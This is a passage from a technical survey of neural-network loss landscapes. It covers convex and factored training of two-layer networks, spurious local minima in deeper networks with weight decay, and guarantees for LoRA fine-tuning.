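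Their third guarantee, the gap bound, is the lower bound from "Checking a candidate and adding a column" obtained by dividing the objective by the test value $\tau$. For gated units, $\tau$ is the largest singular value of the loss gradient with respect to any $Z_i$, divided by $\lambda$, and is easy to compute. For ReLU units, computing $\tau$ again requires principal component analysis in a cone. They also prove that a stationary point is globally optimal if its factors have the largest possible rank, $\min(d,c)$. With several patterns, the factors must have this rank in every block.

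### Rank deficiency does not cover the cone constraints

Sahiner and colleagues also apply both local-minimum guarantees to ReLU units, but their proof does not support this. It treats the objective as a function of $RR^\top$, where $R$ is the stacked factor. This requires the objective to stay the same when the columns are rotated, but a rotation can take the columns of $U_i$ out of the cone. For the rank-deficiency claim, the proof also relies on the 2014 proposition for non-differentiable functions of $RR^\top$, which is false as stated.

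Both guarantees can fail, as a small example shows. The inputs are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with targets $(5,0)$ and $(0,2.5)$, the loss is half the squared error, and $\lambda=2$. Only the pattern in which both inputs are active is included, as can happen when the user samples patterns. The cone constraint then requires the entries of $U$ to be non-negative, while $V$ is free. Suppose there are $r=4$ columns, which equals $d+c$, and every column of $U$ and $V$ is $(\sqrt{0.75},0)^\top$. The product is $\operatorname{diag}(3,0)$ and the objective is 11.125. The minimum is 11, at $\operatorname{diag}(3,0.5)$, which has non-negative factors.

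The point is nevertheless a local minimum. Put small numbers $p_1,\dots,p_4\ge0$ in the second row of $U$, and choose the second row of $V$ to lower the objective as much as possible. To second order, the objective changes by about

$$0.609\,(p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4)^2 - 0.5625\,(p_1^2+p_2^2+p_3^2+p_4^2).$$

This is positive unless all the $p_i$ are zero, because the square of a sum of non-negative numbers is at least the sum of their squares. Changes to the first rows cannot lower the objective either.

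The example leaves out three of the four patterns. If the program also included the pattern in which only the second input is active, and that block had a zero column, filling the column would lower the objective. The example therefore doesn't settle whether the program with every pattern can have such traps. The zero-column theorem does hold with cone constraints, but it requires a zero column in every pattern's block, because a column in one block cannot take on the pattern of another. In the original ReLU network, a single zero unit is enough because it can take on any pattern.

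### Linear self-attention

Self-attention is the part of a transformer that lets each token (a piece of the input, such as a word) use information from the others. In the linear version, the input is an $s\times d$ matrix $T$ with one row per token and one column per feature. Head $j$ computes $TU_jT^\top TV_j$, where the weights $U_j$ and $V_j$ are $d\times d$ and $d\times c$ matrices.

Each head's output is linear in $U_j$ and in $V_j$, so it is a linear function of the rank-one matrix $\mathrm{vec}(U_j)\mathrm{vec}(V_j)^\top$. Summing these matrices over the heads gives a $d^2\times dc$ matrix, and each head contributes one column to each of its two factors. With weight decay, training is again the factored nuclear norm problem. Sahiner and colleagues conclude that for a convex loss there are no spurious local minima with at least $d^2+dc$ heads. They also prove that a local minimum is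 global if the stacked weight vectors of its heads are linearly dependent and the loss is twice differentiable.

For $d=64$ and $c=10$ this gives 4,736 heads. The argument for symmetric factors requires only 641, one more than the smaller of $d^2$ and $dc$, but that is still far more than the dozen or so in a typical attention layer. The theorem also leaves out softmax, which ordinary attention uses to turn scores into weights that add up to one. With softmax, a head's output is no longer linear in $U_j$ and doesn't scale with a fixed degree.

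### Two experiments with the factored problem

Sahiner and colleagues tested the gap bound on 150 points in the plane, arranged in three spirals, one for each class. They trained the gated version with 100 sampled patterns and 1, 2 or 5 columns per pattern, using gradient descent with momentum for 20,000 epochs. They computed the true minimum with a convex solver. Since $d=2$ and $c=3$, three columns per pattern are enough to rule out spurious local minima, so the five-column network has none.

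Gradient descent almost never reached the global minimum. It came closer with stronger weight decay, while the number of columns made little difference. With five columns, every local minimum is global, so the runs that missed the global minimum must have stopped at points that are not local minima. Sahiner and colleagues describe the points where the runs stopped as saddle points that are almost local minima.

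They point out that the gradient is not Lipschitz, so the standard theorems on avoiding saddles do not apply. The step size may be a more direct cause. Their schedule multiplied it by 0.9 whenever the loss stopped falling, as happens near a saddle, and smaller steps slow the escape. The experiment shows that an ordinary training run may not find the optimum even when the landscape has no spurious minima. The gap bound gave a useful indication of which runs had come close.

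The second experiment, now mainly of historical interest, used CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes. Sahiner and colleagues trained a convolutional network in five stages. Each stage was a two-layer gated network in factored form with 256 sampled patterns, and its trained features became the input to the next. Test accuracy was 80.9 per cent with one column per pattern, 81.1 per cent with two and 81.5 per cent with four. They compared these results with a published accuracy of 81.6 per cent for a six-layer ReLU network trained in the ordinary way.

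The factored network took 9,163 seconds to train, compared with a reported 640 seconds for the ordinary one, and other image classifiers were already far more accurate. Factoring does have an advantage over solving the unfactored convex problem, which ran out of memory on a 12 GB graphics card after the first stage. The guarantees apply at most to each stage separately, since no stage adjusts the weights of earlier stages.

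### Recent uses of convex training

More recent work uses the convex problem mainly to make small networks easier to train. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) introduces COALA, which uses the convex two-layer network to fine-tune a model to match people's preferences. Convex solvers are attractive here because they have convergence guarantees and few settings to tune.

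A convex problem can still be intractable. *Exact Convex Reformulations of Linear Neural Networks via Completely Positive Lifting* (2026) rewrites the training of linear networks as a convex problem over the cone of completely positive matrices, which have the form $BB^\top$ where $B$ has no negative entries. Optimising over this cone is NP-hard in general.

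## Networks with three or more layers

In a two-layer network, a local minimum with a zero unit is a global minimum because a unit's output and its weight decay both have degree 2 in the weights. With a third layer, the output has degree 3 but weight decay still has degree 2, and the guarantee fails even for a network with three weights.

### A local minimum at zero

Take a linear network with one unit in each layer, weights $u$, $v$ and $w$, and a single training example with input 1 and target 1. With weight decay, the objective is

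$$f(u,v,w) = \tfrac12(uvw-1)^2 + 0.05\,(u^2+v^2+w^2).$$

At the origin $f = 0.5$. At $u=v=w=0.95$ the output is 0.857 and $f$ is about 0.146. The origin is nevertheless a strict local minimum. At distance $s$ from the origin, the product $uvw$ is at most $s^3/(3\sqrt3)$, so

$$f \ge 0.5 + 0.05\,s^2 - \frac{s^3}{3\sqrt3},$$

which is above 0.5 for $0 < s < 0.26$. All the weights are zero there, so the point meets the zero-column condition without being a global minimum.

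The barrier around the local minimum at the origin is low. Along $u=v=w=t$, the objective rises only to 0.5005, at $t = 0.1$, before it falls. Even so, gradient descent with small steps converges to the origin from any starting point within a distance of 0.17.

The all-zero point remains a local minimum however many units are added, because in a network that is a sum of several such chains, each chain satisfies the same bound. In the factored matrix problem, by contrast, a zero column allowed the solver to escape suboptimal points.

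Haeffele and Vidal (2015) prove that the origin is a local minimum for every convex loss whenever the penalty has a lower degree than the network. Near the origin, the output of a $K$-layer network without biases is at most a constant times $s^K$, where $s$ is the norm of the weights. The loss can therefore fall by at most a multiple of $s^K$, while weight decay grows in proportion to $s^2$. For $K \ge 3$ and small $s$, the weight decay is larger than any fall in the loss.

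The proof breaks at the step that fills the zero column. Replacing a zero chain with $\varepsilon^{1/3}(a,b,c)$ changes the output by $\varepsilon\,abc$ but raises the penalty by $0.05\,\varepsilon^{2/3}(a^2+b^2+c^2)$. After division by $\varepsilon$, the penalty term grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. The filling inequality then holds for any gradient of the loss, so it no longer gives the bound on the gradient that the convexity step needs.

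### A penalty of matching degree

Replacing weight decay with $\lambda|uvw|$ makes the degree of the regulariser match that of the product $x = uvw$ again. The objective depends only on $x$ and equals the convex function $\tfrac12(x-1)^2+\lambda|x|$. Small changes to the three weights can move $x$ up or down from any point, including the origin, so every local minimum is global. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the minimum is at $x = 0.9$, with value 0.095.

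The penalty $\tfrac\lambda3(|u|^3+|v|^3+|w|^3)$ also has degree 3. It is at least $\lambda|uvw|$, with equality when the three weights have the same absolute value, so the two penalties give the same minimum. The sum of cubes keeps the weights balanced, whereas $|uvw|$ stays the same if one weight doubles and another halves. For a network with $K$ weight matrices, Haeffele and Vidal propose the same two forms, using either the product of the matrices' norms or the average of the norms' $K$-th powers.

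A matched penalty turns the spurious local minimum at the origin into a saddle point where both the gradient and the Hessian are zero, so the results on escaping strict saddles do not apply. Suppose gradient flow starts at $u=v=w=0.001$ with the cubic penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$. The weights stay equal, and their common value $t$ grows at the rate $0.9t^2$, taking about 1,100 units of time to reach 0.1. In the two-factor problem with ordinary weight decay of the same strength, the rate is $0.9t$ and the same growth takes about 5 units. Reaching a local minimum, which the theorem assumes, is therefore harder in a deep network than in a shallow one.

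Haeffele and Vidal predicted in 2015 that matching the degrees could significantly improve the performance of deep networks. Standard training recipes still use the sum of squares.

### Parallel subnetworks

In the general theorem, a whole subnetwork takes the place of a column pair. The network consists of $r$ subnetworks with the same architecture, which all receive the same input and whose outputs are added. If $W_i$ stands for all the weights of subnetwork $i$ and $\phi(W_i)$ for its outputs on the training data, the objective is

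$$\ell\Big(\sum_{i=1}^r\phi(W_i)\Big) + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^r\theta(W_i).$$

The loss must be convex and differentiable in the outputs. Multiplying all the weights of a subnetwork by $\alpha \ge 0$ must multiply both its output $\phi$ and its penalty $\theta$ by the same factor $\alpha^p$. The penalty must not shrink to zero for a fixed nonzero output. Under these conditions, any local minimum at which all the weights of one subnetwork are zero is a global minimum, and adding more subnetworks cannot improve it. The proof is the same as for matrices.

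ReLU units, max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values) and convolutions all satisfy the scaling condition, and $p$ is then the number of weight layers. Several common components do not:

- A bias in the second hidden layer has degree 1, while the weighted sum to which it is added has degree 2.
- Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, mix terms of different degrees.
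- Normalisation layers divide by the size of their input, which cancels the scaling.

As in the matrix case, another guarantee does not require a zero subnetwork. If the number of parallel subnetworks $r$ exceeds the number of training outputs (examples times outputs per example), then from any starting point there is a path to a global minimum along which the objective never increases. For 60,000 images in ten classes, this requires more than 600,000 subnetworks.

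Language models have far more training outputs. Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, fine-tuned a model with 124 million parameters on 32.8 million tokens, a small run by current standards. Counting only one output per token, the guarantee would require more than 32.8 million subnetworks, leaving fewer than four parameters for each. A model has one output per vocabulary entry for each token, so the requirement is thousands of times higher. This bound is a worst case, and particular architectures may need far fewer subnetworks.

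Real networks are usually at the other extreme. Haeffele and Vidal point out that AlexNet, the image classifier that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, fits their framework only with its normalisation layers removed, and then as a single subnetwork ($r = 1$). Testing a trained AlexNet for global optimality would require checking whether adding a second complete AlexNet in parallel could lower the objective. Their *Global Optimality in Neural Network Training* (2017) again covers only networks with one hidden layer and networks made of deep subnetworks in parallel.

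A single zero unit in an ordinary deep network guarantees much less. Suppose the unit is in the last hidden layer, the network is at a local minimum, and weight decay applies to the last two layers. With the earlier layers held fixed, the last two form a two-layer network whose inputs are the features computed by the earlier layers. The two-layer theorem then shows that no other choice of the last two layers, of any width, does better on those features. But the features may be poor. At the all-zero point, for example, every feature is zero, so the guarantee holds trivially.

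### Deep linear networks without a penalty

Weight decay causes the spurious local minimum at the origin. Without it, a linear network's objective depends on the weights only through the product $X = W_L\cdots W_1$. Vidal, Zhu and Haeffele, in *Optimization Landscape of Neural Networks*, recount Kenji Kawaguchi's 2016 result that, with squared error, every stationary point of this objective is a global minimum or a saddle point, whatever the network's depth and width. The result does not require a zero column or a penalty.

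Nouiehed and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Learning Deep Models*, explain results of this type through local openness. A map is locally open at a point if small changes in the input can produce every small change in the output that the map allows. If the map from weights to product is locally open at a local minimum, then the product is a local minimum of the loss over all products that the network can represent. Where the map is not open, a local minimum that is not global can appear. For example, $w^3-2w^2+w-1$ has a local maximum of $-23/27$ at $w = \tfrac13$, so fitting it to the value 1 by squared error gives a local minimum there, although a larger $w$ fits exactly.

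Nouiehed and Razaviyayn also give necessary and sufficient conditions on the layer widths for every local minimum to be global. Earlier work had shown that, for general convex losses, this holds when the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input or the output layer. Narrower layers limit the rank of the product, which can create spurious minima, as in the weighted example of Li and colleagues.

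Deep linear networks have a difficulty that two-layer ones lack. In the three-layer scalar network without weight decay, the objective is $\tfrac12(uvw-1)^2$, and its stationary points are the solutions and the points with at least two zero weights. The point $(0,0,1)$ is a strict saddle, since the Hessian there has the eigenvalue $-1$. The origin is a non-strict saddle, since the Hessian there is zero and the objective decreases only at third order. Adding $c(u^2+v^2+w^2)$ makes the Hessian at the origin $2cI$, so weight decay of any strength $c > 0$ turns this saddle into a local minimum. This minimum is spurious for $c$ below about 0.198 and global above that value.

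For matrices, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) describes when strict and non-strict saddles occur. If the product of the weight matrices keeps some singular directions of the best solution but skips one with a larger singular value, the point is a strict saddle. If the product keeps the few directions with the largest singular values and drops the rest, the saddle can be strict or non-strict.

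### Deep linear networks with weight decay

Weight decay on two factors amounts to a nuclear norm penalty on their product, which is convex. With more factors the penalty on the product is no longer convex. Three numbers with product $x$ have squares that sum to at least $3|x|^{2/3}$. For $L$ matrices with product $X$ and hidden layers wide enough not to limit its rank, the smallest weight decay is

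$$\frac\lambda2\sum_{l=1}^L\|W_l\|_F^2 = \frac{\lambda L}{2}\sum_i\sigma_i(X)^{2/L}.$$

For $L = 3$ and $\lambda = 2$ this is $3\sum_i\sigma_i^{2/3}$. It equals 3 at $\operatorname{diag}(1,0)$ and $\operatorname{diag}(0,1)$ but about 3.78 at their midpoint, so it is not convex. The slope of $\sigma^{2/3}$ is infinite at $\sigma = 0$ and the gradient of the loss is finite, so a small enough increase in a zero singular value always raises the penalty by more than it lowers the loss.

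Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classify every stationary point of the squared error $\|W_L\cdots W_1-Y\|_F^2$ with weight decay on each layer. At a stationary point, all the layers have the same singular values, up to factors that depend on their weight decay. The layers' singular vectors line up, so the problem splits into one scalar equation for each singular value $y$ of $Y$. With equal weight decay and the report's scaling, in which both the squared error and $\lambda$ carry a factor of $\tfrac12$, a nonzero singular value $t$ of the layers satisfies, for $L = 3$,

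$$yt - t^4 = \lambda.$$

If $y$ is large enough this equation has two positive solutions. For $L \ge 3$, the classification is as follows:

- If any layer singular value is the smaller solution, or if the network skips a singular value of $Y$ larger than one it keeps, the point is a strict saddle.
- If the network keeps the largest singular values of $Y$, and each $t$ is the larger solution, the point is a local minimum. Keeping none at all also counts.
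- Such a local minimum is global exactly when each $t$, including the zeros, minimises its own scalar objective. For $L=3$ this is $\tfrac12(t^3-y)^2+\tfrac{3\lambda}2t^2$.
- Non-strict saddles exist only when the two solutions coincide for some $y$, which requires an exact relation between $y$ and the weight decay.

Adding a third layer changes the earlier worked example considerably. The table lists the three levels of local minima and one saddle for $Y=\operatorname{diag}(5,3,1)$ and $\lambda=2$, as before, but with three $3\times3$ layers.

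| Singular values of $Y$ kept | Product | Objective | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0$ | 17.5 | Spurious local minimum |
| 5 | $\operatorname{diag}(3.71,0,0)$ | 13.02 | Global minimum |
| 5 and 3 | $\operatorname{diag}(3.71,1,0)$ | 13.52 | Spurious local minimum |
| 3 | $\operatorname{diag}(0,1,0)$ | 18 | Strict saddle |

With diagonal layers, the third unit of each hidden layer is zero in every row. All three local minima therefore have a zero unit in each hidden layer, but two of them are not global. With two layers, every local minimum had the product $\operatorname{diag}(3,1,0)$.

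A solver can stop at a point whose rank is too low or too high. At $\lambda=2$, keeping a singular value of $Y$ lowers the objective only if it is above $2\lambda^{3/4}\approx3.36$, but a local minimum that keeps it exists once it is above about 2.95. A solver can therefore get stuck keeping a singular value of 3, even though dropping it would give a lower objective. The barrier is small, since shrinking the corresponding singular value of the product to zero, with the layers kept equal, raises the objective only from 13.52 to 13.54 before it falls to 13.02.

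Chen and colleagues conclude that, outside the exceptional case, gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, because every other stationary point is a strict saddle. With three or more layers, that local minimum need not be global. Their analysis covers only squared error and orthogonal input data.

Convex duality also weakens with depth. In the two-layer case, the dual problem gives a lower bound equal to the true minimum, which makes an exact certificate possible. *Parallel Deep Neural Networks Have Zero Duality Gap* (Wang, Ergen and Pilanci, 2021) proves that for deeper linear networks with several outputs, the best dual bound lies below the minimum. A certificate based on this bound would therefore fail even at a global minimum. Putting deep networks in parallel and modifying the penalty closes the gap. Haeffele and Vidal require the same two changes.

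### The rank of trained weights

Weight decay often lowers the rank of a trained network's weights, much as it does in the factored matrix problem. But low rank at the end of training is not evidence of global optimality, since the table above includes spurious minima of rank 0 and rank 2 as well as a global minimum of rank 1.

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the weight decay of an image classifier, an image generator, a speech recogniser and a language model, and measured effective rank, which is low when a few singular values dominate and high when all are similar. Stronger weight decay lowered effective rank in all four networks, and very strong decay shrank the weights almost to zero. One would expect this collapse near an all-zero minimum, but the experiment does not establish whether the minimum was spurious.

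Yunis also trained a fully connected network on true labels and on random ones. The network fitted both without error, but its inner layers had a much higher effective rank when the labels were random. Effective rank therefore depends on the data as well as the penalty.

The theory of deep linear networks does not fully explain these results. It predicts that the singular vectors of neighbouring layers line up, as they do at every stationary point in Chen and colleagues' analysis. In the weight decay experiments, Yunis found only weak alignment, except in the language model with the strongest decay. The inner layers of the fully connected network did line up strongly when it learned true labels, even without weight decay, but that network has nonlinearities that the linear theory leaves out. In addition, optimisers such as AdamW do not follow the gradient of the theorems' objective, the loss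 plus a squared penalty, because they apply weight decay as a separate step after rescaling the gradient.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that the usual weight decay of 0.1 leaves the attention matrices of language models close to full rank, including those of the fully trained OLMo-2-1B. A weight decay of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of the product of the query and key matrices, which determines how much each token attends to the others. There is no nonlinearity between the two matrices, so the nuclear norm identity applies directly to their product, as it does to adapters (see "Fine-tuning large models with low-rank updates"). The identity explains the low rank, but it does not guarantee a global optimum, because the loss is not convex in the product.

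Other evidence suggests that a low effective rank can be misleading. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) studied networks that had learned algorithms, and truncated all the main weight matrices to their leading singular directions. At rank 50 the matrices kept about 88 per cent of their squared Frobenius norm, but the networks performed no better than chance. Accuracy began to recover only at ranks of 80 to 100. Stronger weight decay moved the information needed for the task further into the small singular values. Yunis, by contrast, could remove the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last with little loss of performance. The two studies truncated different networks in different ways, so neither settles how many directions a trained network needs in general.

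Andriianov and colleagues point out that a single step of ordinary weight decay multiplies all singular values by the same factor, so it does not by itself favour low rank. Any reduction in rank has to come from the gradient of the loss, which rebuilds some directions and not others. Their alternative subtracts approximately the same amount from every singular value, as a nuclear norm penalty on each weight matrix would. In a language model with 257 million parameters, this reduced the mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 and raised the validation loss by 1.1 per cent. In a model with 500 million parameters, they could compress the weights by a factor of 1.89, compared with 1.14 after ordinary weight decay, while the validation loss rose by at most 4 per cent.

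Penalising the nuclear norm of each weight matrix gives lower rank but moves further from the conditions of the zero-column theorem. The nuclear norm has degree 1, which is already lower than the degree of a two-layer network. By Haeffele and Vidal's proposition, the all-zero network is therefore a local minimum at any depth of two or more layers.

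## Fine-tuning large models with low-rank updates

Weight decay on three or more layers breaks the zero-column guarantee because the penalty has a lower degree than the product of the layers. A low-rank update to a large model is a product of only two factors, so the degrees match again. The guarantee still does not apply, because it requires a convex loss and the loss of a deep network is not a convex function of the update.

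### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on data for a particular task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, freezes the pretrained $m\times n$ weight matrix $W_0$ and trains only an update with $r$ columns in each factor:

$$W = W_0 + UV^\top.$$

Typical values of $r$ are 4, 8 and 16. For a $4{,}096\times4{,}096$ matrix and $r = 8$, the factors have 65,536 entries, compared with almost 17 million in the full matrix. Training starts with random numbers in one factor and zeros in the other, so the update is initially zero and the model behaves as it did after pretraining. Starting with zeros in both factors would not work, because that point is stationary.

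Users often add weight decay. Let $\ell(X)$ be the training loss of the network with weights $W_0+X$. The objective is then

$$F(U,V) = \ell(UV^\top) + \tfrac\lambda2\left(\|U\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\right).$$

LoRA with weight decay is the factored nuclear norm problem, usually with many adapted matrices at once. By the nuclear-norm identity, the minimum of its regularised objective equals the minimum of $\ell(X)+\lambda\|X\|_*$ over updates $X$ of rank at most $r$.

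### What remains without convexity

The usual losses, such as cross-entropy, are convex in the network's outputs, but the outputs depend nonlinearly on the weights, so $\ell$ is not convex in $X$.

Part of the proof of the zero-column theorem still works. Let $G$ be the gradient of $\ell$ at a local minimum $X = UV^\top$ with a zero column. Perturbing the zero column shows that the largest singular value of $G$ is at most $\lambda$, and rescaling the columns shows that $\langle G,X\rangle = -\lambda\|X\|_*$. So $X$ is a stationary point of full fine-tuning with a nuclear norm penalty. To first order, no small change to the weight matrix lowers the objective, whatever the rank of the change. The proof then extends this to distant points with the tangent inequality. That step fails here, so a very different update may have a much lower objective.

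The test for adding a column changes in the same way. If the largest singular value of $G$ exceeds $\lambda$ at a stationary point, a new pair of columns lowers the objective, as before. If it does not, the point satisfies a local condition that does not guarantee global optimality.

### Linearised networks

Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, restore convexity by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the pretrained weights. For training input $x_i$ the approximation is

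$$f_{W_0+X}(x_i) \approx f_{W_0}(x_i) + \langle\nabla f_{W_0}(x_i),X\rangle.$$

Researchers call training that stays close to this approximation the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. A convex loss applied to a linear function of $X$ is convex in $X$. To show that the regime is realistic, Jang and colleagues cite experiments by Malladi and colleagues (2023) in which fine-tuning stayed within it for many, but not all, language tasks.

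With $N$ training examples and $K$ outputs per example, the linearised loss depends on $X$ only through $KN$ inner products, so the dimension count behind the Barvinok-Pataki bound gives a solution whose rank $r$ satisfies $r(r+1)/2 \le KN$.

To show that training can find a solution, Jang and colleagues add a small random term $\langle P,RR^\top\rangle$ to the objective, where $R$ is $U$ stacked on $V$ and $P$ is positive semidefinite. If $r(r+1)/2 > KN$, then for almost every $P$ every second-order stationary point of the perturbed problem is globally optimal. The matrix $P$ plays the same role as the cost matrix in the theorem of Boumal and colleagues. A generic $P$ rules out stationary points where $R$ has linearly independent columns, and the guarantee for dependent columns shows that the remaining second-order stationary points are globally optimal. For that last step they cite the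 2014 proposition on non-differentiable functions, which is false as printed, but their objective is twice differentiable, so the smooth version of the guarantee is enough.

If the Frobenius norm of the perturbation $P$ is below $\varepsilon$, the unperturbed objective at the point found is within $2\varepsilon\|X^*\|_*$ of its minimum, where $X^*$ is a minimiser. The theorem does not cover ordinary LoRA training, where $P = 0$, because any particular $P$ may be one of the exceptions.

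In their main experiment, Jang and colleagues trained a linearised version of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on 32 examples with two classes. Here $KN = 64$, so 11 columns meet the condition. LoRA and full fine-tuning reached the same loss on all six tasks, but lower ranks took longer. The theorem does not explain the difference in speed, but Jang and colleagues suggest that a low rank creates plateaus or saddle points.

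The condition is restrictive for larger data sets. With 16 columns, it covers at most 67 two-class examples, and 10,000 such examples would require 200 columns.

### Low-rank global minima and high-rank failures

Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum*, avoid linearisation and instead assume that the loss behaves well near the solution. Their assumptions for a single adapted matrix are:

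- Full fine-tuning with the nuclear norm penalty has a global minimiser $X^*$ of rank $r^* \le r$.
- For some $\alpha > 0$, every $X$ of rank at most $r$ within distance $D$ of $X^*$ satisfies $\langle\nabla\ell(X)-\nabla\ell(X^*),\,X-X^*\rangle \ge \alpha\|X-X^*\|_F^2$. This condition, restricted strong convexity, concerns only comparisons with $X^*$.
- At the same matrices $X$, the curvature of $\ell$ is at most $\beta$ along certain low-rank directions that share rows or columns with $X$.

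Under these assumptions the guarantee for dependent columns returns, and the proof is short. Suppose $X$ is a second-order stationary point within distance $D$ of $X^*$, and its factors have dependent columns. Then $-\nabla\ell(X)$ is $\lambda$ times a subgradient of the nuclear norm at $X$, as shown above, and $-\nabla\ell(X^*)$ is $\lambda$ times a subgradient at $X^*$. Since the nuclear norm is convex, its subgradients satisfy

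$$\langle X-X^*,\ \nabla\ell(X^*)-\nabla\ell(X)\rangle \ge 0.$$

Adding the restricted strong convexity inequality gives $\alpha\|X-X^*\|_F^2 \le 0$, so $X = X^*$.

If the columns are independent, the largest singular value of the gradient can exceed $\lambda$ by up to $\beta\sigma_r(X)$, where $\sigma_r(X)$ is the $r$-th singular value of the update. This is the price of reusing an occupied column, as in matrix sensing. Kim and colleagues conclude that a second-order stationary point within distance $D$ can fail to be global only if

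$$\sigma_r(X) > \frac{2\alpha}{\beta}\,\sigma_{r^*}(X).$$

If $2\alpha > \beta$ this is impossible, because $\sigma_r(X) \le \sigma_{r^*}(X)$. Otherwise, spurious points may exist, but they use all $r$ columns substantially. They also lie far from the solution, since

$$\|X-X^*\|_F^2 \ge \frac{\sigma_{r^*+1}(X)^2+\dots+\sigma_r(X)^2}{1-2\alpha\,\sigma_{r^*}(X)/(\beta\,\sigma_r(X))}.$$

Kim and colleagues extend the result to several adapted matrices, with separate constants for each, and to solutions that are only approximately low-rank.

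The estimates of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from 1,000 points sampled within distance $D = 5$. The table gives the values for the adapted matrix with the worst ratio. The last column gives the level, relative to $\sigma_{r^*}$, that $\sigma_r$ must exceed at a spurious point.

| Columns $r$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | $\beta/\alpha$ | $2\alpha/\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0061 | 0.0492 | 8.0 | 0.25 |
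| 16 | 0.0029 | 0.0539 | 18.7 | 0.11 |
| 32 | 0.0002 | 0.0726 | 321 | 0.006 |
| 64 | −0.0445 | 0.3371 | none | none |

At 64 columns $\alpha$ is negative, so the theorem does not apply. At lower ranks the positive estimates support the assumption but do not prove it, because the true $\alpha$ is the lowest value over infinitely many matrices and a sample can easily miss the worst ones. For the same reason, the true $\beta$ may be larger than the estimate.

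The rank $r^*$ depends strongly on the penalty. On SST-2, a data set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, full fine-tuning gave updates of rank up to 749 without a penalty, 107 at $\lambda = 0.001$, 5 at $0.005$ and 3 at $0.01$. These training runs may not have reached global minima. At $\lambda = 0.001$, the low-rank assumption fails for the usual LoRA ranks on this task.

The paper's title includes the phrase "fails loudly" because a high rank and a large norm make a bad solution easy to recognise. Kim and colleagues produced a bad solution on SST-2, with $r = 8$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, by starting both factors from large random values. It had a high rank, a large norm and poor test accuracy. Runs from the standard start or from smaller random values did not end this way.

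The paper attributes the success of ordinary training to starting at zero, near the solution. The quantifiable part of this argument is weak. If the loss is non-negative, the minimiser satisfies $\|X^*\|_* \le \ell(0)/\lambda$. With a starting loss of 0.7 and $\lambda = 0.01$, the bound is 70, which is too large to guarantee that $X^*$ lies within the distance of 5 used for the estimates. The theorem also does not cover stationary points more than $D$ from the solution, so a failure there need not have a high rank.

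The table suggests that a smaller rank gives a better-behaved loss. *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape* (2026) finds the opposite effect for the cross-entropy loss. Under its assumptions, there are no spurious local minima when there are enough columns relative to the rank of the target. The number needed depends on a constant that measures how evenly the fine-tuning data respond to low-rank updates. Extra columns help if that constant stays fixed, but estimates by Kim and colleagues indicate that the geometry can worsen as columns are added. The same conflict occurs in matrix sensing.

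Kim and colleagues use general results about saddle points to claim that training ends at a second-order stationary point, but those results do not bound the training time. *On the Convergence Rate of LoRA Gradient Descent* (2025) derives an explicit rate for the original algorithm without assuming that the factors stay bounded. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proves a bound of order $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps for accuracy $\varepsilon$ when the original loss is smooth and bounded below, and develops a modified method for noisy gradients. Neither rate determines whether the final point is a global minimum.

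### The bottleneck rank

Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape*, use the frozen part of the network to explain why a low-rank solution should exist when the loss is not convex.

Suppose training adapts a single matrix with $m$ rows. Let the columns of $H$ be the layer's inputs on the training data, one for each example or, in a transformer, one for each token. The update $X$ changes the layer's outputs by $XH$ and affects the rest of the network only through this product, so two updates with the same $XH$ have the same loss.

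In general, let $\ell(X) = g(\Phi(X))$, where $\Phi$ is a linear map and $g$ may be non-convex. The bottleneck rank $d$ is the dimension of the range of $\Phi$. For $\Phi(X) = XH$, it is $m$ times the rank of $H$.

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues prove that the problem with a nuclear norm penalty has a global minimiser whose rank $r$ satisfies

$$\frac{r(r+1)}2 \le d.$$

The analysis assumes that $g$ is bounded below and lower semicontinuous (its value cannot jump up in the limit), and that the network has no random operations such as dropout. A bottleneck rank of 1,000 gives a rank of at most 44, the same limit as for a Max-Cut program with 1,000 nodes.

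To prove this, take any global minimiser and consider all updates with the same value of $\Phi$. The loss is constant on this set, so only the nuclear norm can differ. Minimising the nuclear norm there is a semidefinite program with $d$ linear constraints, so the Barvinok-Pataki bound applies. The loss need not be convex because $\Phi(X)$ is fixed throughout the proof.

For one adapted layer, a simpler argument gives a better bound. Let $\Pi$ be the projection onto the column space of $H$. Then $X\Pi H = XH$, and replacing $X$ with $X\Pi$ cannot raise the nuclear norm, so some global minimiser has rank at most $k = \min(m,\operatorname{rank}H)$. With 100 rows and ten linearly independent inputs, the bottleneck rank is 1,000, but the projection limits the rank to 10, compared with 44 from the counting bound. The counting bound is never smaller than the projection bound for a map of this form,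 because $k(k+1)/2 \le k^2 \le d$. It is useful for other linear maps, such as the $KN$ inner products in a linearised network, where 500 examples with two outputs give $d = 1{,}000$ and a rank of at most 44.

Nguyen-Chi and colleagues use the projection idea for attention, where each head scores a query vector from one token against key vectors from others and applies softmax to each row of scores. Adding the same number to a whole row leaves the resulting weights unchanged, so the network cannot respond to one direction of the keys in each example. For the update to a head's query matrix, some global minimiser has rank no greater than any of these four numbers:

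- the dimension of the head's query vectors
- the rank of the inputs from which the head computes its queries
- the rank of the inputs from which it computes its keys
- the number of key tokens in the training data minus the number of examples

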